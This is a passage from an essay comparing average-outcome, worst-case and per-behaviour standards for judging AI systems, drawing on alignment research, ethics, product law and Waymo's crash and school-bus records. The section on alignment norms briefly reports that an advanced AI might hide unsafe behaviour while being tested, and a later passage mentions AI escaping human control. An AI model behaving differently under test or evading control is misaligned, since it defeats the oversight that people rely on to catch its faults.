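1. Before the funding decision, planning to use the safe system is worth 100 + 0.5² × 50, or 112.5. Planning to use the risky system gives a 90% chance of saving 150 lives, worth 0.9² × 150, or 121.5. The service chooses the risky system and would accept one extra death to reserve it.
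2. The funding falls through. The risky system is now worth only 0.8² × 150, or 96, while the safe one is worth 100. The service switches, and would accept two more deaths to do so.
3. It saves 97 lives. Had it planned on the safe system from the start, it would have saved 100. If the funding had come through, it would have saved 149 instead of 150.

Someone who maximises the expected number of lives saved chooses the risky system both times and avoids the trap. A risk-weighted chooser can also avoid it by sticking to the original plan, which philosophers call resolute choice. In a reply to Briggs and another critic, Buchak maintains that risk-weighted choosers are rational but concedes that the criticisms point to some drawbacks of the theory.

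Resolute choice leads to a further difficulty, which Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, explains with a bet. The bettor has an equal chance of winning $200 or losing $100. With r(p) = p², and utility equal to money, the bet is worth −100 + 0.25 × 300, or −$25, so the bettor refuses it. But a series of 100 such bets is worth about $4,005, not far below its mean of $5,000. Thoma argues that people face risky choices throughout their lives, and that someone who plans for all of them together should choose almost as expected utility theory recommends.

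Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, replies that the two theories can still differ when the options have equal means or the stakes are very high. System A and System B have equal means. The long-run argument also assumes that the gambles are independent, so that bad luck in one is likely to be offset by good luck in another. The results from copies of a single AI model may not be independent.

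### One fault in every copy

Human errors are mostly independent, whereas every copy of an AI model shares its faults. Suppose 100 separately built systems split System B's million cases equally, and each has its own 1% yearly chance of a fault that would cause 900 extra harms. The mean total is still 1,000 harms a year. At least one system now fails in 63% of years, but in 98% of years no more than three do, which keeps the total at or below 2,800. With r(p) = p², the risk-weighted harm falls from 1,891 to about 1,470. If the 100 systems are instead copies of one model with one shared fault, a fault year again brings 90,100 harms.

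Separate systems also make faults easier to find. If one system rejects a loan application that 99 others would accept, someone can investigate the disagreement. Copies with the same fault would all make the same wrong decision, and a checker could mistake their agreement for confirmation. Researchers call many decision-makers' reliance on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture." Hedden and Raghavan's caveat about clearly better algorithms still applies, since independence would not justify replacing System B with 100 systems that each caused three times as much harm.

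Failures can also become correlated when separate organisations depend on one another. Taleb and colleagues give the 2008 financial crisis as an example. Financial firms had become more interdependent over the preceding decades, while the economic data since the 1980s looked stable. Analysts who relied on those data missed the growing danger that one firm's losses would spread to the others.

The forum essay *Humans are very reliable agents*, written around 2022, notes that McDonald's serves about 70 million people a day. A language model that insulted one customer in 10 million would therefore insult about seven people a day. When the essay's author worked on AI for McDonald's drive-throughs, the developers did not let the language model generate any text, and people had to approve every spoken line in advance. This prevented the model from inventing an insult, which improving the average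 quality of its replies could not have guaranteed.

### Average scores and alignment

Researchers who work on alignment, the problem of keeping an AI system's goals and behaviour compatible with human values, have their own reasons to distrust averages. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) writes that they need to limit a system's worst outcomes and show what nobody can make it do, whereas mainstream AI researchers report average performance and try to show what a system can do. For alignment researchers, the 0.1% of cases that a system got wrong are therefore more informative than its benchmark score of 99.9%.

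An average depends on who chooses the cases. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in response to one in a million possible requests. If users send requests at random, that is the failure rate, but an attacker who finds a request that works can send it every time, and for that attacker the rate is 100%. Navaie adds that an advanced system might hide unsafe behaviour while researchers are testing it, in which case its average score would measure only how it behaves under test.

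This problem is smaller in ordinary driving, because pedestrians do not normally search for the one movement that will confuse a car. The argument is therefore stronger for systems that face determined attackers, or that may be able to recognise a test, than for AI in general. Navaie also says that the risks are fat-tailed (heavy-tailed in the sense above), citing Cirillo and Taleb's study of epidemics among other works, but we can learn little from epidemics about how losses from AI are distributed.

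The paper compares alignment with aviation, where engineers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie does not propose that number for AI, because alignment researchers lack the accident records and well-defined list of failures needed to calculate it. But as in aviation, people should demand stronger evidence of safety when the possible failure is more severe and harder to reverse.

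This principle is more workable than another of Navaie's positions, that any non-zero rate of catastrophic failure should be presumed unacceptable until exhaustive analysis shows otherwise. Navaie also accepts that no finite set of tests can show that a general-purpose system is completely safe. Taken literally, the two positions mean that no such system could pass.

In a pilot review of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that four reported worst-case or adversarial results. All four were studies of attacks or robustness, which are about such testing. None of the ten cited an independent check of its central claim, though nine discussed remaining risks or uncertainty. Navaie was the only assessor, and ten papers are too few to measure how common these practices are. Still, the results suggest that alignment researchers often fall short of the standard Navaie thinks their subject requires.

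### Measuring how bad a catastrophe is

Anyone who wants to limit catastrophes has to say what counts as one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes a scale with two reference points. The first is baseline value, the value the designer can expect if nobody deploys the AI agent. An agent that does worse than this is harmful, but the harm may be trivial, as when a robot knocks over a vase.

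The second reference point is orthogonal value, the value of a world that develops without any connection to what people want. Marklund and colleagues illustrate it with Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with blocks. A player who has spent a long time building a city considers using an AI agent to help. Baseline value includes the existing city and whatever the player would go on to add. Orthogonal value is what the player would get if, for instance, each position in the world held a random type of block, which would erase the city and its parks.

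Formally, orthogonal value is the expected value of a sequence of states that is statistically independent of the designer's preferences and has the simplest probability distribution. The simplest distribution is the one that the shortest computer program can describe. A program of only 12 symbols, by the paper's count, can fill the Minecraft world at random. Marklund and colleagues argue informally that no program so short could specify a city the player would like. They acknowledge that the simplest distribution depends on the programming language, and that someone could invent a language in which the ideal city was the simplest state.

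Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if:

V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

If the baseline value is 100 and the orthogonal value is 0, an agent with a performance of 20 is catastrophic to degree 0.8, because its performance is 80% of the way from the baseline value down to the orthogonal value.

Some earlier theoretical work measured performance against the worst possible value instead. Marklund and colleagues object that a capable agent would produce that outcome only if it were trying to do harm, whereas the main worry about AI is that it will pursue some other goal and cause a catastrophe as a by-product. In Minecraft, for example, a malicious agent would go further than destroying the city and, if the player were terrified of spiders, would build a city of giant spiders.

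Defining catastrophe as the worst possible value is too strict, because almost nothing would qualify. In the example, an agent that reduced the value from 100 to 20 would destroy four-fifths of everything worth having. But if the worst possible value were −900, this would look like a minor setback, because 20 is still 92% of the way from the worst case to the baseline.

However, the definition does not by itself support the outlier standard, because V is an expected value. An agent with a 99% chance of raising the value to 110 and a 1% chance of reducing it to 0 has a performance of 108.9, which is above the baseline and so not catastrophic to any degree. Judging the agent by its worst failures would require applying the scale to each possible outcome and then limiting the probability of the bad ones.

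### What a pure worst-case rule would forbid

A rule that judged work only by its worst possible outcome would forbid almost everything, including most of what people do. A surgeon can kill a patient, and a pilot can deliberately crash a full plane. Because the rule leaves out probability, a one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster would count the same as a one-in-ten chance. A good driver would rate no better than a drunk one, since either might hit a crowded bus stop.

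A workable outlier standard must therefore limit the probability of harm above a stated severity. People can meet strict limits of this kind. *Humans are very reliable agents* estimates that American drivers make one fatal error in about 10 billion decisions, based on one death per 100 million miles and a guess of 100 decisions per mile. The essay contrasts this with the 99.9% accuracy of the best models on a test of reading handwritten digits.

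That comparison favors the drivers, because the test counts every wrong answer while the road statistics count only the errors that killed someone. Readers of the essay pointed out that a driver can correct most bad decisions with the next one, and that institutions have added safeguards so that one person's mistake rarely leads to catastrophe. A fair comparison would give the AI system safeguards too, and then estimate how much harm could still get through.

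For a shared software fault, the answer depends heavily on how soon someone stops the system. System B's fault causes 90,000 extra harms over a year, or about 247 a day. If operators could reliably detect the fault and switch the system off within a week, the fault would cause about 1,730 extra harms. System B's mean would then fall from 1,000 harms a year to about 117, well below System A's, even though the software would be just as likely to fail.

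Switching off an AI system does not stop harm that can continue without it. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* compares two imaginary plane crashes. An ordinary crash kills a few hundred people at most, so safety engineers concentrate on making crashes rarer. If one crash could kill everyone who had ever flown, they would have to concentrate on limiting the harm a crash could do.

In most uses of AI, a single error harms few people. A misread scan harms one patient, and a driving error harms the people near one car. Even if every copy of a system makes the same error, the harm is limited by the number of cases the copies handle before someone intervenes. Harm has no such practical limit if it spreads by itself or prevents people from intervening. This could happen if an AI system helped someone create a contagious virus, released code that copied itself, or escaped human control.

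How much damage a failure could do is not always clear from the task's name. A language model that answers questions about electricity bills can do little damage, but the same model could black out a region if the company also let it operate the grid.

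## The case that some failures are unacceptable at any average

The average-outcome and outlier standards both rank systems by how much harm they do. Supporters of per-behaviour limits object that these rankings leave out who suffers the harm, how it happens, and whether anyone broke a duty to the victim. They think a system can do less harm on average than people do, carry no risk of catastrophe, and still be unacceptable.

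Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, of the University of Miami School of Law, have worked out this view for driverless cars. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, call positive risk balance "necessary but insufficient". They want a car to meet six conditions at once:

- a positive risk balance under comparable conditions
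- no shift of risk onto vulnerable groups
- no negligent driving
- conformity with the industry's own safety standards
- compliance with regulators' requirements on specific risks
- attention to ethical and equity concerns

In one of Koopman and Widen's hypothetical cases, road deaths fall by half, but everyone the cars harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. The cars easily pass the test of positive risk balance, but Koopman and Widen doubt that society would accept them.

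### Risk transfer

The school bus case is an extreme example of risk transfer, in which total harm falls but harm to an identifiable group rises. A milder example is a city where 100 people a year die on the roads until driverless cars replace human drivers.

| Deaths a year | Human drivers | Driverless cars | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle occupants | 80 | 25 | −69% |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 35 | +75% |
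| Total | 100 | 60 | −40% |

Someone troubled by this result who wants to keep a single score could give pedestrian deaths extra weight. The cars save 55 occupants but kill 15 more pedestrians than human drivers do, so they would score worse only if one pedestrian death counted for more than about 3.7 occupant deaths.

Koopman rejects any weighting because weights let safety gains for one group offset losses for another. A limit on pedestrian deaths avoids that, but it can increase total deaths. Suppose making the cars more cautious around pedestrians would bring pedestrian deaths back to 20 but raise occupant deaths from 25 to 45. The limit would require this version, and 65 people a year would die instead of 60. The limit would be much harder to defend if no such version existed, because it would keep human drivers on the road, and 55 occupants would die each year so that 15 pedestrians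 did not.

One reason to give pedestrians special protection is that they get none of the benefit of the ride and never agreed to the extra risk. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security writer Bruce Schneier describes a dispute that partly concerns this point. A neurosurgeon had called driverless cars a "public health breakthrough", comparing them to a drug so effective that researchers stop the trial early. An author of a book on automated driving replied that a company testing a cancer drug cannot excuse deaths by saying that cancer would have killed people anyway. Drug trials do compare deaths with those in a control group, as readers of Schneier's blog pointed out, but patients volunteer for them. Pedestrians did not volunteer to face human drivers either, so their lack of consent is an objection only to the increase in their risk.

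Koopman and Widen note that risk can also move between generations, when today's road users face more danger so that developers can learn to make later cars safer. This objection doesn't apply to RAND's argument for an early launch as long as the first cars are already 10% safer than human drivers and the added safety reaches everyone who uses the roads. If the first cars turned out to be more dangerous than human drivers, they would kill additional people, and others would receive the benefit of safer cars later.

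A car's good overall safety record can also hide harm caused by its automation. New cars usually have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack, so a new car could be safer than the average car on the road even if its computer driver made it more dangerous than a human driver would. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite Noah Goodall, who estimated that early users of one automation feature had 11% more crashes with it on than with it off, although the maker's cars reportedly did much better than the US average either way.

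### Limits in place of a single score

In a later essay, *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that every car in the United States becomes autonomous overnight and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a school-zone crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. Koopman expects the public to reject this outcome and thinks it would have good reason to. He calls such a pattern a "risk hot spot", a set of incidents with a common feature, such as the same type of victim or the same broken traffic law.

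The thought experiment proves less than it seems to. If one fault causes all 10,000 deaths, engineers could presumably save nearly everyone by repairing it, so a supporter of the average-outcome standard would demand the repair too. A fairer test would assume that the fault can't be repaired and that the only choice is between these 10,000 deaths and today's 40,000. Many people would still be uneasy, but it would no longer be obvious that they should choose the 40,000.

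Much of the essay is also about what the public will accept, which may differ from what it should accept. People who distrust machines more than the evidence warrants, as some participants in the algorithm aversion experiments did, would also insist on limits.

Koopman proposes satisficing, an idea borrowed from the economist Herbert Simon. A designer sets a threshold for each requirement and accepts any design that meets them all. Exceeding one threshold does not make up for missing another, just as people in a sealed room cannot make up for a lack of water with extra air. Koopman sees no reason to keep a car off the road once it meets every threshold. In an interview with Autonomous Vehicle International, Koopman likewise put achieving acceptability ahead of optimising safety or profit.

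The later list of thresholds adds some that the six conditions did not spell out. One is that a car should avoid crashes as well as a competent professional driver would, whoever is legally to blame. Another is that robotaxis should not raise road deaths per person in the population by drawing passengers away from safer buses and trains.

Some of these thresholds are hard to apply to a fleet. Koopman wants self-driving cars to avoid any behaviour that could make a human driver lose their licence, but admits that it is unclear how to count violations when many cars have essentially the same driver. Suppose a careful person runs a red light once in ten years, and each car in a fleet of 3,000 does so once in a hundred. The fleet runs 30 red lights a year. A single driver with that record would soon lose their licence, even though each car runs red lights a tenth as often as the careful person.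 A sensible limit would cap the rate per mile or per car.

Limits on particular faults cannot replace the average either. Koopman imagines a city where every car drives as well as a typical 18-year-old. An investigator might find no specific defect, but the roads could be more dangerous than they are now, because most drivers today are older and safer. The investigator would find the problem only by comparing overall harm.

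### What each person could reasonably reject

Philosophers have a more general version of the objection to totals. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism holds that an action is right if it is permitted by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only on their own behalf, so minor complaints from many people cannot add up to outweigh one person's grave complaint. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) gives the example of choosing between saving Ann from a fatal illness and sparing any number of other people a mild headache. A utilitarian has to let Ann die if doing so would prevent enough headaches, whereas Scanlon's theory requires saving her.

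The theory is harder to apply when nobody knows who will suffer. Rüger discusses a case from Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of these vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of full protection and a 0.1% chance of none.
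- Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children and does nothing for 1,000 others, whose names doctors already know.

Contractualists disagree about what the children could complain of. In the ex post version of the theory, a person's complaint depends on the harm they end up suffering. Some children will almost certainly die under Vaccine 2, and a dead child has a stronger complaint than one with a paralysed leg, so ex post contractualists favour Vaccine 1 over both others.

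Frick defends the ex ante version, which considers the prospects each person had beforehand. If full health is worth 10 to a child, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, then Vaccine 2 is worth 9.99 to every child and Vaccine 1 only 8, so every child has reason to prefer Vaccine 2. Vaccine 3 ranks last because 1,000 particular children know it will not help them, even though it leads to no more deaths than are expected with Vaccine 2. Scanlon first held the ex post view but later changed his position, crediting an earlier version of Frick's article.

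The ex ante version often favours the same option as the average-outcome standard, because when everyone faces the same risk, the option with the best average is also the best for each person. The earlier defence of System A relied on this reasoning. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents a dilemma in which the ex ante version is hard to tell apart from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, while the ex post version makes it hard to justify the risks that most public policy creates.

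But the ex post version gives little reason to reject AI. Someone suffers serious harm whether System A or a person does the work, so the strongest complaint is the same. A theory based only on the strongest complaint also cannot explain why 1,000 victims are better than 2,000.

Contractualism and the average can lead to different conclusions when people face unequal risks. Suppose the city in the road example has a million residents. If they all ride and walk about equally, the driverless cars reduce each resident's yearly risk of death from 100 to 60 in a million, and nobody has a complaint ex ante. Now suppose that 800,000 residents only ride and 200,000 only walk. Both groups start at 100 in a million, but the riders' risk falls to about 31 in a million while the walkers' risk rises to 175.

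One way to measure the strength of a person's complaint is by how much they stand to lose compared with the alternative. The cars' arrival raises each walker's risk of death by 75 in a million, while a ban would raise each rider's by 69 in a million. The walkers therefore have a slightly stronger complaint, and the four-to-one ratio of riders to walkers doesn't change that. But if the cars killed 33 pedestrians a year instead of 35, each walker's risk would rise by only 65 in a million, and the theory would allow the cars. On this measure, ex ante contractualism limits the transfer of risk but does not prohibit it.

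Rüger objects that the ex ante version makes too much depend on ignorance. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and forces a bystander to choose between killing the one in the weakest box and slightly disfiguring the other 25. If the bystander can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the weakest box, contractualism requires saving her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being the one who would die. If slight disfigurement is worth 9.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, each hostage's expected value is 9.62 under the killing and 9.52 under the disfigurement. Under Frick's theory, the bystander should then choose the killing, and Rüger cannot see why opaque boxes should matter.

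An AI developer could exploit the same feature. A developer who has never broken down a system's results by group can tell every user that, as far as anyone knows, the system lowers their risk. The developer loses this justification after discovering a group that the system harms. Frick's partial answer is that ignorance excuses a policy only if finding out would take more time or money than can justifiably be required. A developer who could easily check the results for pedestrians, or for patients with a rare disease, would not have this excuse.

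In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes repairing the theory by counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under. According to *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, the ex ante version also fails to explain why victims of useful but risky practices should receive compensation, since it offers them only the assurance that taking the risk had been in their interest.

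### Why a good record is not usually a defence

In a negligence case, a court considers whether the defendant took the care a person of ordinary prudence would have taken in the same circumstances. Koopman and Widen write that saving 1,000 lives does not earn anyone "a coupon for one free homicide". Someone who drives perfectly for 40 years, then runs a red light while drunk and causes a crash, is still at fault, although the good record may reduce the penalty.

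Under one proposal, a computer driver that halves road deaths would get no more leniency than a human driver, and its manufacturer would be responsible for its driving. The law on who is responsible when a computer drives was unsettled when the proposal was written.

The comparison with a human driver is imperfect. A person who has saved 1,000 lives could also have stopped at the red light, so the lives saved don't excuse running it. In software, the same design may both save those lives and occasionally cause a death. Product law already addresses whether the maker could have kept the benefit without the fault.

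*Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) describes three kinds of product defect in American law. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the blueprint, such as a soda bottle that explodes, and the maker is liable however careful it was. The other two are failures to warn and design defects. Courts judge designs either by what consumers would expect or by a risk-utility test, a form of cost-benefit analysis. Under that test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative existed and not using it made the product "not reasonably safe".

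Suppose a cheap change to System A would prevent 50 of its 1,000 yearly harms. Under this test, the maker could not defend leaving it out by saying that people would have caused 2,000 harms, because the test compares a product with a better version of it, not with a human. Total harm still matters in design cases, because a court would have much less reason to call the omission a defect if the change prevented 50 harms of one kind but caused 80 of another.

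This cost-benefit reasoning can conflict with the rule against breaking traffic laws. Koopman and Widen's *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a hypothetical in which a car rolls through stop signs when the way appears clear, and a study finds that this improves overall safety by reducing rear-end collisions. The manufacturer would have a respectable defence under the risk-utility test. But in a negligence case, someone who breaks a traffic law without an excuse is automatically at fault. Koopman and Widen say that manufacturers should follow traffic laws and lobby to change any they find too strict.

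Selbst is mainly concerned with AI that advises people, such as a tool that recommends treatments to a doctor. Selbst fears that such tools could reduce injuries but leave those still injured unable to recover damages in negligence. Negligence law holds people liable only for harm that greater care could have prevented, and a doctor may have no way of telling the tool's mistakes from its successes. A patient who cannot recover damages for this reason would gain more from a compensation fund than from a rule that a good record is no defence.

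### Averages that hide groups

A limit on the risk to a group is useless if nobody knows that the group is at risk. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found such a group among patients with a collapsed lung. They studied a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Overall, the model had a 0.87 probability of giving a random X-ray showing a collapsed lung a higher score than a random one without it, where guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1.

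A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The model scored 0.94 on patients with a drain but only 0.77 on those without, who were still untreated and whose lives could depend on the diagnosis. The overall score mostly reflected the treated patients, because about 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain.

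In standard training, each case pulls the model's settings towards values that reduce the error on that case. Azhir, Murphy and Estiri, researchers at MGH CLAI, calculate that if a condition affects 1% of patients, the combined pull of those patients is at most about 1% as strong as everyone else's. This holds only if a rare case pulls no harder than a common one. Once a model handles common cases well, much of the remaining pull comes from cases it still gets wrong, so it may learn the rare ones too. Experiments are therefore needed to show how far training neglects rare patients, but the paper offers clinical examples instead.

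An average can conceal large differences between groups of patients, as lung cancer treatment shows. Mutations in the EGFR gene occur in 10–15% of non-small-cell lung cancers in Western populations. Certain targeted drugs work in nearly 70% of patients with these mutations, compared with 10% of unselected patients. If 12% of patients have a mutation, they account for 8.4 of those 10 percentage points, and the drugs work in only about 2% of everyone else.

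Azhir, Murphy and Estiri propose reporting the gap between a model's performance on common and rare cases. In MGH CLAI's example, a model is 95% accurate on typical cases and 60% accurate on rare ones, so the gap is 35 points. They also suggest training models to give rare cases extra weight, while requiring performance on common cases to stay above a set baseline. They call the choice of weight "profoundly political" and would leave it to committees that include doctors, patients and ethicists. They still accept averages for vaccination programmes and emergency triage.

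An average can hide failures even when a model is tested only on rare diseases. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) describes a test group of "less-rare" diseases with 1,167 cases of 81 diseases. Neurofibromatosis type 1 accounts for 405 of the cases, and the five most common diseases account for about 60%. A model could do well on this group by recognising a handful of well-known diseases. Averaging the scores within each disease first, and then across diseases, would prevent that.

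Hidden groups can also mislead a hospital that is choosing between models. Earlier studies had found that models with higher accuracy on data like their training data usually do better on data from elsewhere. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this holds within groups. For chest X-rays, they trained 1,800 models on four image collections and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across the models, accuracy on images like the training data and accuracy on the fifth collection had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect.

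They then had an algorithm search for images on which the pattern reversed. It found 55,000, or 77% of the new images, on which the correlation was −0.60, so models that did better on familiar images tended to do worse on these. In six other test sets, the largest group with a clear reversal ranged from about 6% to 47% of the images or texts. Neither random groups nor groups of the hardest images showed the reversal. The researchers also checked each group on models they had not used to find it.

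A model can be more accurate overall but less accurate for most patients. In an invented example, Model X is 70% accurate on 77% of patients and 95% accurate on the rest, while Model Y is 72% and 70% accurate on the same groups. Model X has higher overall accuracy, 75.8% compared with 71.5%, but Model Y is slightly more accurate for the larger group.

The MIT correlation does not measure how much accuracy is lost on the 55,000 images. As the example shows, the loss could be as small as Model X's two points. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes one of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6–75% of new data. That is a stronger claim than a negative correlation supports, because the correlation shows only a tendency across many models. The 55,000 images also do not form a distinct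 medical category. One group of lung-lining conditions appears in 68% of them, compared with 61% of all the new images.

Finding these groups is difficult. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that methods for improving a model's results on its worst group generally require knowing what the groups are, and hospital records often lack the necessary labels. Searching through many small groups also produces false alarms. Suppose human drivers kill an average of four people a year in each of 100 groups, and driverless cars halve the risk for every group. About five of the groups would still record more than four deaths in a given year by chance alone. A rule that no group may fare worse therefore has to specify the groups in advance or require strong evidence before it applies.

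### Where the three views part

Supporters of the three views would often approve the same system. Whether they do depends largely on four things.

When Koopman and Widen wrote, American drivers had about one fatal crash per 74 million miles, and robotaxi companies were claiming perhaps one to three million miles each. Nobody could estimate a death rate from so little driving, but a regulator could already count how often the cars ran red lights. Even a committed supporter of averages can accept behavioural limits as a substitute until there is enough driving to estimate that rate.

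Being able to bound the rare harm matters mainly to supporters of the outlier standard, who have little left to object to if a system's worst failure can injure only a few people. Supporters of per-behaviour limits would still object to a car that passed stopped school buses, even if the harm were bounded.

Better data would not settle whether one group may bear more risk so that others bear less. Two people could agree on every number in the road example and still disagree about whether to allow the cars.

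The disagreement also matters less if developers fix failures quickly. Suppose a self-driving car saves many lives but regularly fails to notice children leaving school buses. A supporter of averages would keep it on the road during the repair, while a supporter of limits would suspend it, at least near schools. If the repair takes a week, the choice makes little difference. But if the maker cannot find the cause, or decides that the fault is too rare to be worth fixing, the supporter of limits would keep the suspension in place, even if more people died as a result.

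## Is a better crash record enough? The evidence from driverless cars

Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, gives more than half a million rides a week in American cities. On average, its cars crash far less often than human drivers do, but they have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses and into freeway lanes closed for construction, apparently without hurting anyone. Supporters of the three views can therefore judge the same real system differently.

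### Waymo's average record

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's figures through June 2026. Over more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. There is no sign here that the cars shifted risk onto pedestrians, who seem to have gained even more than road users in general.

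These percentages depend on an estimated human baseline, since no group of people drove the same trips. In outline, an analyst divides the number of crashes human drivers had in the same places by the miles they drove there, then multiplies that rate by the driverless miles. The result is the number of crashes expected from human drivers over the same distance.

It is hard to count crashes the same way for human drivers and driverless cars. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) describes how researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a group funded by American insurers, dealt with this. People fail to report about half of their crashes and a third of those that injure someone. Driverless-car companies report far more, and until 2025 federal rules made them log even incidents such as a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot.

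The researchers started with the crash reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024 with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. They removed hundreds of duplicates, along with incidents in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had happened. That left 736 crashes. For each one, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. A crash that set off an airbag counted, but one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene did not. Only 22% of the crashes qualified.

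Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes while driving themselves for about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. That was 68% below the rate for the 222 billion miles people drove in the same places over the same period. This implies a human rate of about 4 per million miles, or about 200 crashes over Waymo's distance.

| | Waymo's own figures | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Period | through June 2026 | 2021–2024 |
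| Driverless miles | over 270 million | about 50 million |
| Crashes worth reporting to the police | – | 68% fewer |
| Injury crashes | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Crashes causing serious injury or worse | 95% fewer | – |
| Injury crashes involving pedestrians | 93% fewer | – |

The two injury figures almost match, although IIHS used older data and cleaned it separately. Both rely on mileage that Waymo supplied, so they are not fully independent.

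Only a very large error in the baseline could erase the advantage. If people really had injury crashes at the same rate as Waymo's cars, the analysts who found an 82% reduction would have overstated the human rate by a factor of more than five. Correcting for the third of injury crashes that people do not report raises the human rate by half. Even if Waymo's baseline wrongly included that correction, the reduction would only fall from 82% to 73%.

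IIHS's result varies by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. Waymo began limited service in Austin only in 2024, so the sample there was small. If people would have had four crashes over the same distance, for example, one more Waymo crash would move the result by 25 percentage points. The Austin figure is weak evidence that the cars were worse there, but the study also gives Austin's residents no local evidence that the cars were better.

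The institute criticized the federal data more than the cars. Companies have to report crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, had 50 of the crashes that the researchers judged reportable, but without its mileage nobody could calculate a crash rate. The institute's president, David Harkey, said these cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but that the present reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

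### Objections to the record

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so a crash rate from old miles may not apply to today's cars. But much of the record is recent. NHTSA says Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025, so it drove about 170 million of the 270 million miles over the next year.

The more serious problem is that a large total can hide a bad software release. The version that caused the first school-bus violations ran on most of the fleet for about nine weeks, at about two million miles a week. If it had been as dangerous as a human driver for all 18 million miles, and every other version had been 82% safer than people, Waymo would still have been more than 75% safer overall.

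Waymo also chooses where and when to drive. In May 2026, it suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars that had driven into flooded areas (SFist, 2026). People who crashed in those storms add to the human crash rate, while Waymo's rate leaves out the hours when its cars were parked. Comparing drivers in the same cities removes only part of this advantage. The mix of roads may put Waymo at a disadvantage. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and Waymo carried no passengers on California's freeways until November 2025, so a human baseline that included freeway miles would make its earlier record look worse than it was.

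Reimer also objects that remote staff help the cars when they run into trouble, so the crash record reflects the staff's work as well as the software's. This makes little difference to a passenger, who gets both. It matters more for predicting what happens as the fleet grows, because a larger fleet will match the record only if the staff can keep up with it. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has raised concerns about the industry's use of remote staff.

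Driverless cars also haven't driven enough yet to prove a low death rate, since human drivers would have had only about four fatal crashes over the same 270 million miles. The reduction in serious-injury crashes is the best substitute so far.

Even together, these objections are unlikely to cancel an 82% reduction, but they give stronger reason to doubt that it will last. Reimer accepts human drivers as a starting benchmark but thinks a service has to become "magnitudes safer" to expand.

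### The school-bus violations

According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software update caused the first school-bus violations. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other vehicles with priority. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do, and by mid-September most of the fleet was running it. After the update, the software could treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

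The earliest case Waymo knows of happened on September 22. That month a Waymo in Atlanta went around a stopped bus while children were getting off, and a video of it led NHTSA to open an investigation in October. NHTSA thought earlier incidents were likely, given how many miles the cars were driving.

Austin's school district learned of its own cases only because of the one in Atlanta. Its bus drivers had reported nothing, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, but the district's police reviewed footage from the buses' cameras and found a series of violations. The district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, and a city without them might have found no violations.

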